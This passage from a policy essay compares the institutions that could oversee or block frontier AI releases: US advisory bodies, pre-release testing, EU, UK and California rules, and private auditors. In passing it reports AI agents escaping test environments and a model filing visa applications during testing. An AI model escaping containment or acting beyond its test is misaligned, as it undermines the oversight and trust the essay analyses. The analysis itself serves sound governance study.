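The Constitution also limits who may sit on the panel. The president nominates the government's principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. Congress can let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who work under someone else's supervision.

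In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law must take office in one of these ways. The case concerned the Federal Election Commission, where congressional leaders had chosen four of the six voting members. The Court said that a commission chosen this way could gather information but could not make rules or enforce the law. By the same logic, five outsiders picked by a university could publish their opinion of Larch 4 but could not stop its release.

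A court can overturn a correct ruling because the person who made it was improperly appointed. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had appointed the judge who heard a case against an investment adviser. The Supreme Court decided that the commission itself should have made the appointment and ordered a new hearing before a different judge. Larch could make the same argument against a panel that had correctly found its model dangerous.

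The rules are strictest for a panel whose decisions are final. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Court held that patent judges, as inferior officers, couldn't make decisions that no superior in the executive branch could reverse, and it let the director of the Patent Office review their decisions. Congress therefore has two ways to set up Larch's panel. It can require the Senate to confirm all five members, which may leave seats empty for long periods, as has happened at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Or it can let a Senate-confirmed official, perhaps the commerce secretary, overrule the panel, which gives a politician part of the decision.

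### Advice from outsiders

If the panel only advises, it avoids these problems but probably falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers most groups with outside members that a president or agency sets up or uses for advice. A committee needs a charter before it meets. Its members must represent a fair balance of views, and neither the appointing officials nor special interests may inappropriately influence their advice. It must make its papers available, announce its meetings and normally hold them in public, although it can close a session to protect secrets.

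These rules make advice more trustworthy, but no one is required to follow it. In November 2020 the Food and Drug Administration asked a committee whether the one favorable trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned, which was the only response open to them, as it was for the members of Axon's ethics board.

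The act also doesn't apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials, which is a large gap. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, a federal appeals court held that outsiders could attend such a group's meetings without bringing it under the act, as long as they had no vote or veto. An official task force on AI could therefore meet privately with Larch and its rivals without hearing from a hospital.

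### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the agency that manages the federal workforce. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

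Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump's post about the group. The post gave it the tasks of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and handling the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. The post did not mention any powers for the group.

The Force made its first demand before it had a charter. By 13 October, it had told AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and correct it immediately (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The demand was a response to visa applications that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted while under test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan 2026) quotes a warning from the Force's leaders that late notice and inadequate fixes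 "will not be tolerated".

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started the 120 days it has to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which end around 12 February 2027. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of models and accountability for them.

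Stan reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead work on the White House accord. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

So if Larch waited a month to report that Larch 4 had escaped its test environment, the Force could complain but could not fine the company. To do more, the Force's leaders would have to use powers from their other jobs. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act if Larch had told customers that the model had never escaped. But the FTC decides by a vote of its commissioners, and late notice to the Force isn't deception in itself. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies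 and Kupor oversees personnel rules, and neither job includes regulating AI developers. Michael works for a department that buys technology, so a company that hopes for contracts has a reason to listen to him.

In November the Justice Department created a similarly named unit to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its targets include foreign agents, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Federal prosecutors could already pursue all of these, so the unit changes their priorities more than their powers.

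The dates that the Force has obtained from companies also depend on consent. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a White House statement that the companies "agreed" to hire auditors by 31 December and "will aim" to have board committees meet by 31 January 2027. A company that missed either date would break a promise to the administration but would not break the law.

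Federal officials run the Force, so the advisory committee act probably doesn't cover it, even if the Force meets regularly with companies. The science council has members from outside government, so the act covers it. The public may therefore learn more about how the council assessed the risks than about how the Force decided to respond.

The appointment rules would cause difficulty if Congress gave the Force a veto over releases, though they don't while it only coordinates. Its four leaders hold offices that normally require Senate confirmation, and the Supreme Court has let Congress add duties to an existing office if those duties are related to the office's original work. Judging cyberattack risks could plausibly be related to Clayton's job, but it would be hard to relate to Kupor's.

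### Testing before release

A separate arrangement lets the government see models before they go on sale. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), he had withdrawn an earlier version a few weeks before, after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing. Reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws at scale had made the subject more urgent.

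The order invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) says the National Security Agency administers classified benchmarks for the reviews. Developers can work with the government to choose trusted partners who also get early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), emphasizes protecting military and civilian government systems.

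The reviews can build on the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops standards and measurements and doesn't regulate companies. Davis Wright Tremaine says major developers have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

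Larch could give the testers Larch 4 at the start of February. If they found that the model could break into hospital networks, they could tell Larch, urge it to delay the release and help hospitals fix the flaws. Even if Larch refused, hospitals would have a few weeks' head start on criminals. But the benchmarks are classified, so Larch's engineers might struggle to check the result or learn exactly what to fix.

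Ropes & Gray calls the system "voluntary in form", but it may not be voluntary in practice. No statute obliges Larch to submit its model, but if its chief executive thinks refusing will bring some other punishment, she may treat a request for two more weeks as an order.

Congress could make CAISI's power explicit. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In late November, Tam surveyed the congressional proposals for mandatory safeguards in *United States* and found that none had become law.

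### The case for coordination without regulation

The administration argues in the June order that America leads in AI partly because it refuses to "stifle" the industry with burdensome rules. A coordinating body has some advantages over a new regulator. Trump could set up the Force in days. Several agencies already have useful powers and information, and somebody has to decide which of them acts when a model escapes. A company may also speak more freely to officials who can't punish it.

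Clayton expects the group to examine existing law and consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. He has pointed to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC developed risk models with the industry. It is sensible to learn how AI companies operate before writing rules for them, especially if the rules would take years to amend.

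But the comparison with finance supports regulation at least as well as it supports voluntary coordination. Banks discuss their risk models with the Federal Reserve knowing that it can restrict their business. Larch, by contrast, can end the discussion if it disagrees with the Force about how dangerous its model is.

The Force's membership also weakens the claim that companies can speak to it freely. Its leaders include the chairman of the FTC, and an essay on the government's powers over AI from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, cites reports that the FTC is already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. A company's lawyers will therefore probably want to read any incident report before it goes to the Force.

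The Force also has to both promote American AI and manage its risks. The Atomic Energy Commission once promoted nuclear power while regulating it, and Congress split the agency in 1974 partly because the two jobs conflicted. The conflict is milder at the Force, which grants no licenses, but it may still affect what goes into the 120-day report.

### Pressure without published rules

The Cato Institute mainly objects that companies keep acquiring new duties while nobody has defined the government's role. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies keep their commitments, and no threshold defines when a company has failed to do so. Michael has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". Cato calls this possible jawboning, in which officials use threats to get an agreement they then describe as voluntary.

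Congress gave the power over exports to the president and the Commerce Department, so Michael could not himself carry out the threat he described. The threat may still work, because Larch's chief executive would hardly rely on which department holds that power if a senior official hinted that she might lose her foreign customers.

Under American law, a company can usually sue over a final agency decision, and a judge can set the decision aside if the agency can't justify it. Cato's argument that companies have no appeal and no published reasons to challenge is therefore too strong as a general claim. But it is close to correct for export controls, the power Michael mentioned, because Congress exempted them from most of this review. And when a company gives in to a threat, there may be no formal decision for a judge to review.

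An older case shows that courts can stop informal pressure. In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from objectionable books. It sent distributors notices listing such books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the commission had no power to ban books or enforce its notices.

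That precedent would help a company if officials pressed it to change a model's political answers, which is one of Cato's fears. It would help much less if they pressed Larch to fix a cyber risk, because the company would first have to show that the pressure was aimed at speech. Courts are unlikely to treat every safety test as censorship, although Cato argues that much AI development and use involves protected expression.

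The objection has more force against vague powers than against strong ones. A statute that let a panel block Larch 4 after a failed test, with written reasons and an appeal, would give the government far more formal power than it has now, but it would also resolve most of Cato's complaints.

### How much Europe lets its institutions delegate

European judges first set a similar limit in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidize scrap metal. An Italian company, Meroni, challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can strictly supervise their use, but not discretion wide enough to let another body make policy. That body must also meet the duties the institution itself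 would have, such as giving reasons for its decisions.

The court relaxed this doctrine in January 2014. EU lawmakers had given the European Securities and Markets Authority the power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion. The court disagreed because the legislation limited when the agency could act and required it to consult others and review its measures regularly, and because companies could challenge those measures in court. An EU agency could therefore bind private companies directly, even when its decisions involved judgment.

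On this reasoning, the EU could perhaps let a specialist agency suspend a model that had failed a defined test. Letting the agency decide how much AI risk Europeans should accept would be much harder to defend, because that decision resembles the policy discretion that the court refused to let the High Authority delegate.

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the problem of handing decisions to a separate agency by leaving them with the Commission. Under the Act, the Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, it can send a reasoned alert to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model, ask for safeguards or, in a serious case, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

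The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can't fine anyone or stop a release.

If Larch sold its model in Europe, an alert might start an investigation, but the Commission could also do nothing. If the Commission did restrict the model, Larch could ask the EU courts to annul the decision, and those courts could cancel or change a fine. Larch would therefore have a named decision-maker, a statutory test and a judge, which is most of what Cato finds missing in Washington. This clarity depends on leaving the decision to the Commission, so the experts could not restrict the model themselves, even if they recognized a danger weeks before the Commission was ready to act.

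### Britain's testers

The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published their joint pre-release evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

British ministers can hire researchers and sign agreements with companies without a statute, but they need one to impose new duties on a company. That principle goes back to a 1610 ruling against James I. Parliament has not given the institute power to demand access to a model or stop a release. If its testers found Larch 4 dangerous, they could tell Larch and warn ministers. Ministers might then use other laws, but the institute's finding would not itself delay the launch.

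This arrangement gives the institute good reason to be useful to developers, who can stop cooperating at any time. It also limits how hard the institute can press them, because an unwelcome finding or a request for more time might lead them to withhold the next model.

### A mandate from California's voters

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a Californian, filed a proposed ballot measure to create an AI regulator without waiting for the legislature, and he amended it in January. *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) proposed an independent state commission with seven members. The governor would appoint three, the attorney general two and legislative leaders the other two. Members would serve six-year terms and could be removed only for cause.

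Appointments by legislative leaders would raise constitutional problems in a federal agency, as they did in *Buckley*. State law is more permissive. In 2005 California's Supreme Court upheld a coastal commission with members appointed by legislative leaders.

Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the commission before a "capability expansion", meaning an increase in a system's abilities, reach or independence that materially raised the risk of harm. Companies that the commission had certified for good practices would give 14 days' notice, and others would give 45. Only an emergency order could stop a certified company's expansion.

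If Larch were uncertified and planned to launch on 1 March, it would have to file by 15 January. The commission could then delay the launch by up to 180 days, until late August, if it found all of the following:

- Larch's plan for preventing harm was materially inadequate.
- A certified company had shown that better practices were feasible.
- The weakness created a material risk of harm.
- The delay was necessary to stop Larch from getting ahead of certified competitors with better protections.

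Larch could end the delay early by fixing the problem, and could ask a court for a fast review. If the commission missed its own deadlines, the expansion could go ahead.

This is a clever answer to a company's complaint that waiting will only help less careful rivals, because the delay falls on the less careful company. Its obvious weakness is that Oldham's text forbids the commission to delay the whole industry, and if no company has shown better practices in some area, the commission can't delay any of them over it. When agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments in 2026, a commission might have found that no company had a better practice to copy. It could still have used its emergency powers, but only on substantial evidence of extreme danger.

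The proposal also shows how quickly technical triggers become outdated. One temporary trigger was a 20% improvement on any of several benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A model that already scores above about 83% can't improve its score by 20%, since the result would exceed 100%. Leading models had passed that level on all four named benchmarks by 2025. A separate trigger based on computing power would probably have covered new frontier models anyway, and the commission could have replaced these criteria with its own.

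The commission could also have required advance approval for expansions it classed as high-risk. This would have gone beyond delay and given it something close to a veto, at least for those models. The measure defines the limits on delay orders much more carefully than the approval process.

*A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a nonpartisan review by California's Legislative Analyst's Office, estimated that the commission would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which companies would mostly have covered through fees and penalties. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California.

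If voters had approved the commission, it would have had a better answer to Estlund's question about what makes someone boss than the Force has from a presidential post. California's constitution stops the legislature from changing a statute that voters passed without their approval, unless the statute allows it. This protects a mandate against lobbying but can also preserve mistakes in it. A majority of Californians could consent to the commission on their own behalf, but not on behalf of the hospital in Brazil.

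Oldham needed 546,651 valid signatures to put his measure on the ballot. It did not become law. Tam's late November survey of state rules mentions no California commission that could delay a model.

### The legal powers of each body

The table lists each body's formal powers as of December 2026. A body with only the legal power to advise may have much more influence than the table shows if companies fear what its members could do in their other jobs.

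| Body | Legal basis | Degree of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | Presidential direction, plus the separate powers of its members' own offices | Advise and coordinate |
| President's science council | Presidential direction, under the advisory committee act | Advise |
| CAISI | Commerce Department's existing authority and agreements with developers | Advise, after testing |
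| EU scientific panel | AI Act | Advise, including through formal alerts |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | AI Act | Veto, with review by the EU courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' general powers and agreements with developers | Advise, after testing |
| Proposed California commission | Ballot measure that did not become law | None; it would have had a power to delay, and possibly a veto over high-risk expansions |

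## Private auditors in place of public inspectors

A government can have private auditors check Larch 4 in place of public inspectors, usually at Larch's expense. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 1405* (2025) cited the state government's limited resources and expertise as a reason to ensure that qualified private auditors were available.

How much power this gives the auditor depends partly on who writes the standard that Larch must meet and who chooses the auditor. The auditor needs access to Larch's records and perhaps to the model. Its power also depends on whether its findings go only to Larch's managers or also to the state, and whether a bad result leads to a blocked launch, a fine or nothing.

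People also use the word "audit" for two different jobs. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Larch did what the law or its own rules required. In an evaluation, testers find out what Larch 4 can do, for example by asking it to break into a practice network. A company with lax rules can pass a compliance audit and still release a dangerous model.

### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

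1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that staff fix the problems they identify.

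Larch's auditor would therefore report to Larch's directors. If it found that nobody had been watching Larch 4 during training, the directors could order a fix, but the accord gives no public official power to punish the company. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so the audited companies will help write the standards their auditors apply. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Coordination can help every company be cautious without losing as much ground to rivals, but the companies could also use the meetings to agree to slow competition or set an easy test.

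### California's two laws

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must show its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The IVO therefore has a lot of freedom in how it tests Larch 4, while the state judges whether the IVO is competent to do so.

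A June 2026 version of the bill would have given the state a stronger role by creating a seven-member commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about every industry that uses AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The enacted law has no commission. To help identify standards, the agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

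SB 813 doesn't require Larch to hire an IVO, and the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The IVO has no statutory right to see anything, so its access depends on its contract with Larch. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its own methods, governance and funding, rather than on what it found at Larch.

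AB 1405 regulates people who audit the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and a state agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Newsom has since ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster, according to Random Lengths News.

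Legislators weakened one of the independence rules in AB 1405. An early version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final digest describes a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. On that wording, an auditor could accept a job with the company as soon as the audit ended.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a significant addition to what is required in California and New York, which rely on companies to report on themselves.

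Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier model safety and must be allowed to see all the materials it reasonably needs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result.

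Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the law. DLA Piper (2026) quotes narrower wording that limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks, like those California requires under SB 53. The difference matters because each company writes its own framework. If Larch's framework allowed the release of any model that couldn't shut down a national power grid unaided, the auditor could report that Larch had followed its framework even if Larch 4 could break into hospital computer systems.

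The report must explain any material departure from the rules, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, Larch must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

A bad report doesn't stop a launch. The attorney general can sue and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that has just reached the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. Nobody else can sue under the law, so the hospital in Brazil would have to rely on the attorney general or find another legal claim.

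| | White House accord | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The companies, partly through joint meetings | IVOs propose methods, and a state agency sets the criteria for designating them | The statute, which has each company write its own framework |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | The company | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, which must have one every year |
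| What the auditor may see | Whatever the company agrees to show | For IVOs, whatever the contract allows | All materials it reasonably needs |
| Who receives the findings | A committee of the company's board | The company | The company, two state offices and, with redactions, the public |
| What a failed audit causes | The board committee should see that staff fix the problem | No automatic penalty, though the audit may matter in a lawsuit | Published findings and a possible suit by the attorney general |

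None of these arrangements lets an auditor stop Larch 4. All three give auditors the power to advise, the lowest level on the scale from advice to deciding alone, and Illinois adds publicity.

### Evaluators inside the company

Annual audits are poorly suited to decisions that a company makes in a day, such as OpenAI's in June 2026 to let a suspicious cyber evaluation continue. An outsider working in the building might have seen the same evidence and objected.

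In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded third-party evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both commitments are voluntary, so either company could end its own without breaking a statute.

Embedded evaluators also need permission to speak publicly. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law under which evaluators would see a company's unredacted risk report, have access to its most capable models, and then publish a review. They would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise disclose their concerns, including about how the company had treated them. On those terms, an evaluator at Larch could publicly dispute the test results in February, whereas a strict confidentiality agreement would limit the same evaluator to writing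 the chief executive a memo.

Evaluators who work inside a company also find it harder to stay independent of it. If they eat lunch with the product team every day, they may come to share its confidence in the product. Rotating them between companies would help, but each new evaluator would need time to learn how Larch works.

### Hadfield's regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, has made a fuller case for private oversight. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed what they called regulatory markets. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

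Competition would give these regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods. They could pay salaries that a state agency can't match, and could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new statute. The government would still decide how much risk was acceptable, which would answer part of Estlund's objection to rule by experts.

SB 813 resembles part of this plan, because private organizations (IVOs) propose their own methods and the state decides which organizations to recognize. But it does not require anyone to buy their services, and it sets no outcome that must be met. Without those requirements, IVOs may have few customers, and those customers may prefer an undemanding IVO.

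Hadfield and Clark expected that some regulators would be tempted to win customers by being lenient. They proposed that the government monitor results and withdraw the licenses of regulators that fell short. This could work well for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare regulators' records. It would work much less well for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose the state will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe among a regulator's clients, but a lax regulator allows a 1 in 100 chance. The lax regulator still has about a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years (0.99¹⁰), compared with about 99% for a regulator that meets the target. The state would therefore learn very little from a decade without a catastrophe about which kind of regulator it had licensed.

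Officials could count near misses instead, such as a model escaping a test environment without doing damage. They could also repeat a sample of each regulator's tests. Both would help, but the state would need some of the expertise it hoped to get from the private regulators.

### Pressure to stay on good terms

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs because they want the labs to keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio reported his testimony in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

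This admission is notable because auditors have a business reason to say the opposite. It also points to a gap in the California and Illinois rules on fees. A flat fee removes the reward for a favorable result, but an auditor who annoys Larch may still lose next year's contract. Even an evaluator who works for free needs Larch's permission to test the next model.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the choice of auditor can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published their results in 2013, randomly selected some factories for a system in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people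 repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The economists changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Repeating a pollution measurement is also much easier than repeating an evaluation of Larch 4. Still, this is better evidence than most arguments about AI audits have, and it suggests that having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor is worth trying.

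In November 2026, a four-person panel convened by Newsom, which included Hadfield, recommended that California license IVOs and revoke the licenses of those without enough independence or technical expertise. It also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors. Assignment would address Saurous's complaint more directly than licensing, because an auditor would no longer need Larch's goodwill to get its next job. But state officials could misuse this new power, for example by sending a lenient auditor to a company they wanted to keep in California.

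The panel would also have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Those changes would bring California closer to Hadfield's original proposal than SB 813 did.

### Too few qualified auditors

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources to do complicated audits. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but few organizations in 2026 could evaluate a frontier model.

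Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported AB 1405, replied that demand would draw people into auditing and that a registry would help. Illinois also left about 18 months between signing its law and requiring the first audits. That is probably long enough to train people to check records against a framework, but it may be too short to train many who can find a dangerous capability that Larch's own engineers missed.

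Scarcity also makes it harder to punish a bad auditor. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after prosecutors charged it over the Enron scandal, left only four very large accounting firms. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG but settled instead of indicting it, partly because its collapse would have left only three. If California had three IVOs capable of testing Larch 4, it would have a similar reason to tolerate poor work from one of them.

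### Audits as legal cover

SB 813 originally offered AI companies legal protection if they passed an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described an early version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-designated private body had certified. More exactly, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could have tried to prove otherwise.

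Suppose criminals used a certified Larch 4 to shut down a hospital in San Diego, and the hospital sued Larch for negligence. Under the early bill, the hospital would have had to overcome the presumption the certificate created. Every certifier's approval would have had the same effect in court, so Larch would have had a good reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

The rationale for the proposal was that companies may not volunteer for audits without some reward, because audits are expensive and can produce embarrassing findings. But a presumption of care makes sense only if the certificate is good evidence of care, and when the legislature was considering the bill, nobody knew whether it would be.

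Under the enacted law, an audit that follows the identified standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. A jury could hear that Larch had hired a respected auditor and also that the auditor had skipped the most important test. This gives Larch less protection than a presumption would, and so less reason to hire an IVO. Compulsory audits avoid this trade-off because the state doesn't have to offer companies anything in return.

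### What the Constitution allows private bodies to decide

If Congress went further and let auditors block releases, it would give public power to private organizations. The leading case against this is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A federal law let the companies that mined most of the country's coal set maximum hours and minimum wages by agreement with representatives of most miners, and the remaining companies had to comply. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people who held the power might have interests opposed to those of their competitors.

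The comparison with the White House accord is fairly close. As long as the accord is voluntary, the six signatories can write standards for themselves. If Congress made those standards binding on Larch without government review, Larch could object that its rivals were regulating it.

Congress rewrote the coal law so that industry boards proposed prices to a public commission, which could approve, change or reject them. The Supreme Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the private boards worked under the commission's authority.

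The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private nonprofit forecasts how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate the companies pay. The challengers argued that the commission simply adopted the nonprofit's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the nonprofit gives advice and the commission makes the decision.

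An AI law could follow the same pattern. An IVO could test Larch 4 and recommend blocking it, and a federal agency could decide whether to block it. But an agency can satisfy this rule even if it agrees with its private adviser nearly every time, so an agency without its own testers could leave most decisions to the IVO.

The timing of the review can matter as much as the right to it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision, tried to expel a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. The SEC could have reviewed the expulsion only after it took effect, and by then Alpine might have gone out of business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a divided federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win its claim that expelling it before SEC review was unconstitutional.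 The court let FINRA continue its case but barred it from enforcing an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine's time to seek review had run out.

This was a preliminary ruling about a very severe penalty, and the court didn't decide whether every private sanction needs advance review. Larch could use it to make a strong argument if an IVO tried to withdraw its only permission to sell AI models. The argument would be weaker against a two-week delay, which Larch could survive. When a model is already doing serious damage, waiting for review could be more dangerous than acting without it, so an AI law would do better to leave any immediate halt to a public official, as California's proposed shutdown power would.

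State legislatures have more freedom to delegate, because the limits come mainly from their own constitutions. The federal guarantee of due process still limits a state's ability to give a private party power over that party's competitors. Neither Illinois's auditors nor California's IVOs can order a company to do anything, so the 2026 laws probably don't raise the problem.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

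In June 2026 Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block unsafe models. The FAA is a useful comparison partly because it has long let aircraft manufacturers do some of the agency's work. From 2009, Boeing could choose employees to check on the FAA's behalf whether its aircraft met federal rules. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this program, and an FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw them.

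Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers did not.

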